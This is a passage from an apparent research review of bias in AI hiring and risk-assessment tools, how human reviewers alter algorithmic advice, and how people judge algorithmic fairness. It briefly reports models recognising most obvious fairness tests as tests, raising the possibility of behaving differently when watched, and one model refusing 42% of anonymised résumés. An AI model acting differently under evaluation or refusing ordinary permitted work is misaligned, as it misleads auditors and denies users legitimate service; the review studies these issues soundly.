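Which group a model favors can depend on what researchers ask it to decide. Most of the models Gerszberg and colleagues tested were more likely to hire women than men but recommended lower pay for women, although the overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in the same direction in salary estimates. They gave 2,484 résumés male and female versions, and five older or smaller models estimated salaries 1.0–2.8% higher for the male versions. One of these models was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women in the callback test. The male versions also used words such as "decisive", while the female versions used words such as "empathetic". On a sample of 300 résumés, the researchers swapped the names and the descriptions separately. Male-coded descriptions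 raised the estimate in every model. In the role of an ordinary recruiter, three of four models also gave higher estimates when the name, title and pronouns were male, but GPT-4o-mini did not.

The preference for women in ratings also appears outside English. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used a language model to convert 60 real, anonymised American résumés into the standard Japanese format. Five models then scored them from 1 to 10. Female names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on average, even though men hold most management posts in Japan.

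Other studies find no average effect. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four recent models on Indian résumés and found no significant difference in scores between surnames linked to disadvantaged castes and other surnames. Individual scores could still differ sharply. With two qualifications missing, GPT-oss-120b gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, although both had scored 85 on the complete résumé. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and some favoured the disadvantaged group.

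The newest models in these audits also showed no clear bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models with 40,726 requests: Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients by rating them, deciding yes or no, or ranking four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race and gender was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black names scored 0.05 points higher than White names on a 1-to-5 scale, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

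Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black candidates by 1 point in the test by Gao and colleagues, so a newer model alone does not explain the difference. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 base applications in each field, and few of them may have been close to the threshold, where a name is most likely to change a yes-or-no decision. Gao and colleagues' audit covered thousands of jobs and probably included more borderline cases. Vohra and Ravikiran also checked their method by planting artificial disparities in the rankings. It reliably detected the large ones but not those as small as the effects in dispute.

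### How the design of an audit changes its result

Some of the disagreement comes from how the tests are designed. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked nine models to compare résumés with the same qualifications but hints of different ethnic backgrounds. When the instructions forbade ties, the models selected minority applicants only 39% as often as Anglo-Australian ones. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

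Chen and Xiao call the 39% figure spurious. That seems right if the figure is meant to show whether the models rate one group as better qualified. But an employer with one interview slot and two equally qualified applicants has to choose one, and if the model tends to break ties against one group, members of that group would still lose interviews.

The order of the applications also affects the models' choices, but not always in the same direction. Chen and Xiao's models mostly picked the first résumé when they had to choose. All four models in the Indian study did better when the stronger résumé came second, and two of them picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, but the estimates were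 too imprecise to show that order mattered more. An auditor can cancel the effect by presenting every pair in both orders, but the effect remains when an employer shows the model each list only once.

Realistic detail can bring out bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first repeated earlier tests with instructions not to discriminate and found almost no bias. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Meta's description of its culture praised diversity, but deleting those phrases made little difference.

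Asking the models for reasons before the decision also had unpredictable effects. It removed the racial gap in three leading models when the prompt described Meta, but the gap returned when the prompt also demanded high selectivity.

A model may also behave differently if the request is obviously a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the requests from their earlier tests and asked what the requests were for. The models described 89% of the comparisons between identical applications with different names as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of those in which the researchers had varied the applicants' qualifications to disguise the test. We can't conclude that the models hid a preference in the obvious tests, because they ranked otherwise identical applications equally every time, even when the only difference was a hobby.

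Auditors can introduce bias by accident too. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black names scored 0.32 points lower than White ones. Their schedule had put the Black names on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. In the Japanese study, telling the model to disregard name and gender reduced women's advantage only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Karvonen and Marks tried four anti-discrimination instructions, and the 12-point gaps still appeared. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither appealing to diversity and inclusion nor asking for reasons worked consistently, and that asking for reasons made models at least 15% less likely to hire anyone. Keita and colleagues had the models play a senior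 expert with fairness training, and the pay gap remained.

Reading a model's explanations does not reliably reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, yet neither was ever mentioned in the model's written reasoning.

Removing the name works better when the name is the only clue. In the Japanese study, it eliminated nearly the whole gender gap, which was almost guaranteed because the male and female versions differed only in the name. The software replaced each name with a placeholder, and GPT-4o refused to process 42% of these résumés, so an employer would have to check that removing names does not cause some applications to fail.

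Real résumés contain clues to ethnicity besides names. Chen and Xiao left out names and listed the same languages for every applicant, but varied the community work and interests. The models still identified the applicant's ethnic background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and right between 9% and 69% of the time when the clues were faint. Karvonen and Marks found that some models favoured applicants with links to historically Black colleges.

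A model that can infer someone's background does not necessarily use it. When Chen and Xiao's models scored the résumés one at a time, any overall difference between minority and Anglo-Australian applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. Removing names is therefore a sensible precaution, but it would not have affected the pay difference that came from words like "decisive" and "empathetic".

A more technical remedy edits the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, v. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for texts about Black candidates and for texts about White candidates, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They did the same for gender. While the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces v with

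v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v points along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose the averages along the race direction are 2 for Black candidates and 4 for White candidates, so b = 3. A résumé that measures 2.4 on this scale becomes 3, and so does one that measures 4.1. The later steps of the calculation can then no longer tell the two apart along that direction.

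The edit kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. It also worked for the college clues, although the researchers had found the directions from a separate set of texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The evidence covers only four open models and two comparisons, Black with White and male with female. An employer that uses a model through a company's website or programming interface can't make the edit itself, so the developer would have to offer it.

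### What equal treatment of pairs leaves out

A model can make the same decision on every pair of résumés that differ only in name and still put one group at a disadvantage. Suppose it rejects everyone with a career break of more than a year, but no other qualified applicants. If 10 of 100 qualified men and 30 of 100 qualified women have had such a break, the false negative rate is 10% for men and 30% for women. An audit that only changes names would find no gap, because the name never affects the decision. To find this problem, an auditor needs realistic applicants from each group rather than copies of the same résumé under different names.

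An audit of one model also can't show how many employers will reject the same person. The earlier example of five lenders illustrated this risk, and Bone and colleagues measured it for hiring. Base models consistently rejected 5.6% of applicants, while post-trained models consistently rejected 17.3%. The share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age, mainly because of age. Part of the increase after post-training is probably because models that are better at identifying weak applications tend to reject the same ones.

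The main limitation of the paired test is that it does not measure how good the ratings are. The base models in the study by Wang and colleagues came close to equal treatment, but their ratings barely depended on qualifications, so they would have been almost useless to an employer.

Researchers have begun to test whether models' judgments reflect applicants' qualifications. Roy and colleagues removed required skills from résumés or added desirable ones, and 15 experts reviewed which versions should rank higher. The models' scores from 0 to 100 tracked these changes better than their yes-or-no decisions did. MiniMax-M3, for example, lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72 to 60 when three required skills were missing, but it shortlisted the weaker résumé every time. When asked directly whether each required skill was present, the models detected between 26% and 87% of the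 removals. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models do not consistently choose the better-qualified of two candidates, or decline to choose when the two are equally qualified.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) compared small language models with simple keyword matching. The best language model was better at recognising qualified candidates, but its decisions changed more often when a résumé was reworded without changing the competence it described. Applicants who know how to phrase a résumé, or can pay for help, may therefore gain an advantage unrelated to the job.

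These studies check a model against qualifications that researchers wrote into a résumé. None of them follows real people into a job to see whether those with higher ratings do better work. An employer could try, but it sees the performance only of people it hires, which is known as the selective labels problem. It would have to hire some applicants whom the model rated poorly and judge everyone's work by a measure less open to bias than a supervisor's opinion.

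## What happens when people review the algorithm's advice

Many of the systems above leave the final decision to a person, such as a recruiter, a caseworker or a judge. Fair scores don't guarantee fair decisions, because the reviewer can treat people with the same score differently. Suppose a model recommends loans for 100 of 200 applicants in group A and 100 of 200 in group B. A loan officer follows the recommendations, except that she turns down 10 of the recommended applicants in A and 30 in B. The recommendations satisfy demographic parity, but the officer approves 45% of A and 35% of B. An auditor who tests only the model will miss the difference. Overrides can also narrow a gap, if the officer corrects mistakes that fall mostly on one group.

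Reviewers can go wrong in several ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, however accurate it is. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For example, a reviewer might accept a warning about a minority applicant that they would have questioned for somebody else. A reviewer who accepts all the advice passes on any bias in the model, but selective adherence can create a disparity even when the model is unbiased.

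### Kentucky: the same advice, different judges

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee scored the defendant on 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, then phoned a judge to report whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge set bail within a few minutes. In June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override it by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The scoring did not change, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk score. The study covered about 131,000 cases, and its comparison group was high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

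Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to avoid money bail. The recommendation raised that chance by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Overall, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, there would still have been a gap of 3.3 points, because a larger share of Black defendants had high scores.

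Most of the racial difference arose because judges differed in how much they followed the recommendation. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed it less, and once Albright accounted for each judge's own response, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75%. A disparity like this can arise even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose one judge hears 900 white and 100 Black defendants and sets no money bail for 60% of each group, while another hears 500 of each and sets none for 30%. Together they spare 49% of the white defendants and 35% of the Black defendants from money bail. It is unclear why the judges responded differently. The link between their responses and their defendants' race was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for whether the county was rural, so something else about urban courts may explain it.

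The recommendation's effect is surprising because judges already had access to the risk levels. Albright argues that it protected them from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can see that a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the law moved some of the blame for a lenient decision from the judge to the legislature. Lenient decisions also rose by 14 to 15 points, from 66%, for defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a score to see that such people are low-risk, so it is less likely that the law worked only by drawing attention to risk levels that some judges may have ignored.

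The effect on who left jail was much smaller, partly because some defendants are released anyway by paying money bail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the advice, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. A forecast that assumed full compliance would have overstated the reform's effect about ninefold.

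### Virginia: overrides for reasons other than risk

In the early 2000s Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just on either side of the cutoff. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the advice influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative sentence got one.

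Judges departed from the advice most clearly for defendants under 23. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the risk score substantially, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to show leniency to those under 23. Even so, introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had fully followed the advice.

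Not all these overrides were errors. The score predicts only reoffending, but a sentence also depends on how blameworthy the person is, so the judges were correcting for what the score left out. They don't seem to have been better than the algorithm at judging risk. Stevenson and Doleac built a second prediction model from the criminal records and found no sign that its estimates explained when judges departed from the official advice. This is not conclusive, since a judge may notice things that neither model includes.

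The effect on racial disparities is less clear. Statewide, the scores did not detectably change the racial gap in sentences, although the data could not rule out that Black defendants' sentences became about 12% longer relative to white defendants'. The gap grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

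Virginia judges locked up fewer low-risk people and more high-risk people, the total stayed about the same, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of less reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that following the algorithm strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. That study found markedly less jail time for low-risk offenders, which is compatible with an unchanged total, but also signs that judges discriminated against Black offenders.

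### Two randomised trials

In Kentucky and Virginia, researchers had to infer what judges would have done without the advice, but trials in Wisconsin and Utah randomly assigned which cases came with it. Both trials tested the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of US jurisdictions use for bail decisions. It calculates risk scores from a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. The scoring formula is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation.

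In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the assessment if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four Utah counties. The percentages below are shares of all cases in each half of each trial.

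| | Wisconsin, not shown | Wisconsin, shown | Utah, not shown | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment recommended against release without cash bail | 36% | 35% | 34% | 36% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% | 58% | 52% |

The recommendations were harsher than judges' decisions in Wisconsin but much more lenient than judges' decisions in Utah. When the assessment favoured release without cash bail in Utah, judges required cash bail in 80% of cases if they did not see the assessment and in 72% if they did. In both states, the advice brought decisions closer to the recommendations, but only by about 6 percentage points.

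People can agree with the advice more often without making better decisions. Selective labels again make accuracy hard to measure, but Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the random split to solve part of this problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants. Without the assessment, judges require cash bail from 250, and 200 of the others offend. With it, they require cash bail from 240, and 190 of the others offend. Because the split is random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released without cash bail. If 10 fewer of them were released that way, 10 more must have got cash bail. The total with cash bail still fell by 10, so it must have included 20 fewer people who would not have offended. Researchers can therefore estimate the change in both kinds of error without knowing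 how many errors there were in either half.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to the Wisconsin cases and found that the assessment made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy. They also estimated that replacing the judges with the recommendations would have led to substantially more false positives, meaning people who had to pay cash bail although they would have caused no trouble without it. The increase was especially large for non-white arrestees. Human review therefore seems to have prevented some harm in Wisconsin, but mainly because the judges were more lenient overall. The study did not find that the judges were good at spotting wrong recommendations.

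The assessment had little effect on racial gaps among men in Wisconsin. Judges already required cash bail from men more often than from women of similar risk, and seeing the assessment may have widened that gap. This finding is tentative because the data are preliminary and include only 400 women. In Utah, whether the assessment appeared to improve decisions depended on how much weight Imai and colleagues gave to the harm of cash bail, with more weight favoring the assessment.

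### Stereotypes and biased advice

Experiments with invented cases can directly test whether people accept advice because it matches a stereotype, which court records rarely show about judges. In two experiments, members of the public read a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it.

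A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may differ from the general public in other ways, so we can't tell how much the scandal mattered. We also can't tell whether any effect would last.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would catch discriminatory advice. About 1,400 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, and their review did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own biases still had some influence.

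Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found something similar in 2025, using simulated AI recommendations of the kind a language model might give. Their 528 participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they received no advice or unbiased advice. When the recommendations favoured one group, the participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

Reviewers in the experiments on teachers faced a different task, which may explain the apparent conflict with these results. Someone who reads evidence that contradicts a prediction about one teacher has a reason to doubt it. A recruiter who sees a recommendation for one of several plausible candidates usually doesn't, because the bias becomes visible only across many decisions. Telling recruiters to watch for discrimination is unlikely to help much if they never see the overall pattern.

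### Does requiring human review help?

Some laws require human oversight of high-stakes systems. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) found that US job seekers valued human involvement about as much as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Green, whose argument for judging the policy instead of the model appears earlier, thinks legal requirements for oversight can do harm. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight the rules expect. The promise of human review then makes a flawed tool look acceptable, and the agency that chose the tool can blame the employee who failed to correct it. He would instead make the agency justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence, before deployment, that its form of review works.

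The usual reply is that review fails when conditions are poor, and that trained reviewers with enough time, information and authority do catch errors. The evidence is strongest for the role of information. Economists who compared bail judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and to react less to recent dramatic cases. This supports Green's doubts about reviewers in general but also shows that good review is possible. A rule that gives every reviewer the same freedom to override will mostly give it to people who use it badly.

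Giving people the authority to reject an algorithm's advice is not enough to ensure that they correct its unfairness. Judges in all four states could reject the advice. The doctors in the hospital programme described earlier made the final decision on many admissions, yet they corrected very little of the software's racial disparity. Training and time may matter more, but the two court trials varied only whether judges saw the assessment, so they did not test either.

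An agency can find out whether its reviewers help by withholding the algorithm's advice in a random share of cases, as Dane County did, and recording the recommendation and the final decision in all of them. It should then compare overrides by group and by reviewer. In Kentucky, this comparison would have shown that most of the new racial gap came from differences between judges, which no correction to the risk score would have removed.

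## How people judge whether a decision was fair

A refused loan applicant has to judge whether the decision was fair from the result, the questions she had to answer and the letter she received, because she doesn't know the lender's error rates or how often its loan officers override the model. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, and their theories lead to different predictions about how people will judge algorithms.

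### Control, rules, standing and quick cues

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began by studying courtroom procedures. Bobocel and Gosse's history of the field, *Procedural Justice*, describes simulated disputes in which Thibaut and Walker varied who controlled the evidence and who controlled the verdict. People preferred procedures that let them present their own evidence, and thought them fairer, even if a judge alone decided the outcome. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) call control over the evidence process control and control over the verdict decision control. Thibaut and Walker attributed the preference to self-interest, since presenting evidence gives people indirect influence over the verdict.

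On this theory, it shouldn't matter much whether a machine or a person decides. Applicants have no say when the decision is based only on their credit report, whether a model or a clerk reads it. If they still think the model is less fair, they may be assuming that the clerk would have listened.

In 1980, Gerald Leventhal, who studied how people share out rewards, proposed six criteria for a fair process. He was mostly speculating, according to Bobocel and Gosse, but later studies supported the criteria. The second column below gives thoughts that a loan applicant might have about an algorithm.

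| Leventhal's criterion | What an applicant might think |
|---|---|
| Consistency across people and over time | It uses the same formula for everyone. |
| No self-interest or preconceptions | It has no friends to favour, but it may have learned from biased records. |
| Accurate information | It knows only what is in my file. |
| A way to correct mistakes | I don't know whom to ask. |
| Attention to the concerns of those affected | Nobody consulted people like me. |
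| Agreement with accepted moral values | A machine shouldn't judge people. |

Whether people think an algorithm is fair depends on which of these criteria they have in mind, so the criteria don't imply that people will think algorithms unfair. An applicant who worries about a prejudiced loan officer, for example, may well prefer an algorithm.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in 1988 that self-interest could not explain all the findings. They proposed that people also learn from a procedure whether an institution regards them as full members of the group, and that they look for neutrality, good intentions and respect. In an early study of encounters with the police, people were more satisfied if the police had taken them seriously, whether or not they received a citation. Even a neutral machine can't respect anyone, and applicants may feel that an employer who uses one doesn't think they are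 worth a person's time. We therefore expect algorithms to get their lowest ratings on personal treatment, and to lower people's opinion of the employer as well as of the decision.

Lind later helped develop fairness heuristic theory, which explains how people judge a decision when they have too little information to assess it properly. They form a quick impression of its fairness from whatever cues they have, and this impression guides how they respond. Most people don't know how a particular model works, so they have to rely on general beliefs about machines, such as that machines have no emotions or that they miss what makes a person different. The theory doesn't predict whether people will favour the human or the machine, but it suggests that a small change in what they hear could reverse their preference.

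### Pooled results from hiring and management

*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 365 results from 73 samples in 53 studies, with 24,578 participants. In a typical study, some participants read that an algorithm had decided on a job application, and others read that a person had made the same decision. The detailed figures come from *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (Moritz, 2025). They are correlations, and a negative number means that people rated the algorithm lower than the human.

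| Rating | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional justice (explanation and treatment) | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.11 |
| Trust | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.09 |
| Attractiveness of the employer | −0.16 | −0.22 to −0.11 |
| Procedural justice | −0.14 | −0.20 to −0.07 |
| Fairness | −0.13 | −0.21 to −0.05 |
| Intention to pursue the job | −0.12 | −0.20 to −0.04 |

These differences are small. With groups of equal size, a correlation of −0.13 means that average fairness ratings differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the group with the human decision-maker would give a higher fairness rating than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For interactional justice, the figure is about 62%.

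The pattern roughly fits Lind and Tyler's theory, with treatment at the top of the table and a lower opinion of the employer too. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the order could be partly due to chance. There were also too few studies to pool ratings of distributive justice, so we can't tell from this meta-analysis whether people think algorithms produce less fair outcomes or only that they reach them in a less fair way.

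The true effect on fairness also varies a lot around the average of −0.13. Moritz's estimates of the variation within and between studies together imply a standard deviation of about 0.23. If the true effects follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of them favour the algorithm.

The researchers tested five possible reasons for the variation, this time pooling all kinds of reaction.

| Comparison | Correlations | Statistically significant difference? |
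|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides alone, or supports a human decision | −0.16, −0.04 | Yes |
| People receive the decision, or work with the algorithm | −0.14, −0.04 | Yes |
| The decision affects the participant directly, or affects others | −0.14, −0.10 | No |
| Applicants, employees, or human resources staff | −0.14, −0.13, −0.07 | No |
| Interviews, screening, or career development | −0.17, −0.15, −0.18 | No |

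Both significant results had p-values of 0.03, which is fairly weak evidence when researchers test five factors. The first concerns human involvement, which the next section covers. The third comparison is surprising because we might expect people to object more strongly when their own job is at stake. However, most of the "affected" participants only imagined applying for a job, so the studies may have captured little of the difference between being judged and watching someone else be judged.

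Some of the same researchers had reached a similar conclusion about business and management more broadly in a smaller analysis. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, pooled 67 results from 21 studies with 7,818 participants. People saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and more threatening than human ones, and organisations that used them as less attractive. The average age and the share of women in a sample made no difference in either analysis. Culture made a difference in the smaller analysis, but in the larger one the participants' country affected only how they felt about the organisation. The two analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

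### The feeling of being reduced to a number

Two studies are the usual source for the idea that people dislike algorithmic decisions because they feel reduced to data. In one, an online experiment, Lee (2018) described four managerial decisions and varied whether an algorithm or a person made them. Some decisions, such as scheduling work, needed mechanical skills, and others, such as hiring, needed human skills. Participants thought the algorithm was about as fair as the manager when the decision needed mechanical skills, but less fair when it needed human skills. They associated a human decision with social recognition, and many found it dehumanising to have a machine evaluate them.

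Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair*, called the second explanation "algorithmic reductionism". People think that an algorithm turns qualities into numbers and ignores circumstances. Suppose an employee sold less than usual this year because she was covering for two sick colleagues. If a manager gives her a low rating, she can believe that he considered this and still found her work lacking. If an algorithm gives her the same rating, she may assume that it counted only her sales. In four laboratory experiments with 798 people, and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation, participants judged algorithmic decisions less fair than identical human ones. Their belief that algorithms leave out such information helped to explain why.

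In Newman and colleagues' account, people's complaint is largely about accuracy, one of Leventhal's criteria, because they think the decision rests on worse information. They may be right or wrong about that, and an employer could try to include the missing facts. But the people in Lee's experiment who felt dehumanised might still have objected if the algorithm had known everything about them.

Later research also suggests that the task matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each study's setting on whether people would think AI more capable than humans and whether the task called for personal treatment. Where AI seemed more capable and personal treatment unnecessary, as in forecasting sales, participants favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations. In all other settings, they favoured humans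 by 0.50. This test is limited because the coders were guessing at beliefs that the original participants may not have held.

The meta-analysis of hiring and management found no difference between tasks, but this is weak evidence against Lee. Interviews, screening and career development all involve judging a person, and the meta-analysis didn't compare them with a task like scheduling.

Research on consumers offers a more direct test. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average difference of 0.21 standard deviations in favour of humans, close to the figure for fairness in human resources. The statistical output for this analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*, shows a preference for humans of 0.13 when the AI recognised a person's uniqueness and 0.24 when it did not. We would expect a difference in this direction if people object to being treated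 as a number, but it could easily be due to chance.

### Winners and losers

People judge a decision's fairness partly by whether they like the result. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, showed 929 people four scenarios in which an AI system distributed something of value, and varied whether the participant benefited. A favourable result was the strongest predictor of how fair participants thought the system was, ahead of how much the system revealed about its workings and how far the task seemed to need human qualities. A favourable result also predicted trust in the system and willingness to use it.

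People also care about how a decision is made. MacCoun's *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005) reviews three decades of research in which people cared a great deal about how an authority reached its decision. Brockner and Wiesenfeld examined how process and outcome combine, and the usual finding is that process matters more to people who lose. A rejected job applicant, for example, has more reason than a successful one to ask how the employer decided.

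The experiment by Esch and colleagues doesn't show whether people would rather be turned down by a person, because all its participants judged an AI system. Experiments that include both kinds of decision-maker have had conflicting results. *For me or against me?*, a set of six experiments with 2,794 people, found that after an unfavourable decision people thought AI fairer than a human and reacted less negatively, apparently because they saw AI as unemotional. It is harder for a rejected candidate to put the decision down to personal dislike when it came from a formula rather than a manager.

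Moritz reports an experiment in which 483 people imagined that an employer had accepted or rejected them. Among those rejected, people trusted the decision-maker less when the decision was algorithmic than when a human made it. Among those accepted, there was no such gap. Moritz had expected this pattern, reasoning that people take credit for success and blame the decision-maker for failure. However, the trust gap did not differ significantly between the rejected and accepted groups, so the experiment doesn't establish that rejection made people trust the algorithm less.

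The two findings may also be compatible, because one concerns fairness and the other trust. Someone could believe that an algorithm was unbiased and still doubt that it can identify a good candidate. On fairness alone, the six experiments are the better evidence. They also give some support to fairness heuristic theory, because the advantage of AI shrank when the researchers reminded participants that AI can be biased. Judgements that change after one reminder probably didn't rest on much knowledge of how the decision was made.

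### Compared with which human?

When people are asked whether an algorithm is fair, they usually compare it with an alternative that the question doesn't name. In the consumer studies, participants preferred a human expert to AI by 0.27 standard deviations, but had no preference between AI and a non-expert human. About four-fifths of the results compared AI with an expert, so someone who deals with an overworked clerk in real life may mind the algorithm less than the average suggests.

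The preference for humans was also twice as large when the same participants saw both options (0.38) as when each saw only one (0.19). The smaller figure is more relevant to most job applicants, who see only one. However, the studies of human resources did not show this difference between the two designs.

People's expectations of a human decision-maker also depend on their past experience. In three experiments with 82, 83 and 216 participants, Moritz found that people who had experienced discrimination by humans objected less to algorithmic management. Earlier discrimination by an algorithm made no difference to how people viewed algorithmic management compared with human management. In written answers, participants tended to attribute an algorithm's discrimination to indirect causes such as biased data, but to blame a human's discrimination on that person. The belief that algorithms ignore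 context could therefore make the process seem crude but also make deliberate prejudice seem less likely.

Judgments of fairness also depend on the institution making the decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked people about decisions in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Fully automated decisions got the lowest fairness ratings, but participants also thought human decisions were less fair in policing than in school admissions or refugee placement. People who distrust human decision-makers do not always prefer an algorithm. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, objected to both.

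### Imagined decisions and real ones

Only three of the 53 studies of human resources were field experiments. In most of the others, participants read a short invented story (a vignette) and rated how fair the decision in it seemed. Vignettes let researchers change one detail at a time, such as whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, and so isolate its effect. But participants lose nothing when an algorithm rejects them in a story. They also know only what is in the story, so they may rely more on general beliefs about machines than real applicants would after weeks of dealing with the employer.

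The consumer studies have the same problem. Of their 440 results, only 21 came from field settings and only 67 measured what people did instead of what they said. According to the paper's summary, the preference for humans shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the individual comparisons are less convincing.

| Kind of result | Preference for humans (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Behaviour / other measures | 0.14 / 0.23 |
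| Other samples / online samples | 0.16 / 0.26 |
| Field / other settings | 0.25 / 0.21 |

None of the three differences is statistically significant, and the one for field settings is in the opposite direction from what was expected. So we can't assume that people's objections would either disappear or stay the same outside the laboratory.

People may also object to a system and use it anyway. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, analysed 943 results on robots, chatbots and algorithms, and found that customers can be sceptical of them while valuing their performance. Customers can go elsewhere, but when people depend on the institution judging them, their behaviour is a poor guide to whether they think it is fair. In Amsterdam's welfare pilot, none of the applicants opted out of the model. Perhaps most didn't mind, but they may equally have missed the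 option, or feared that opting out would look suspicious to an office checking for fraud.

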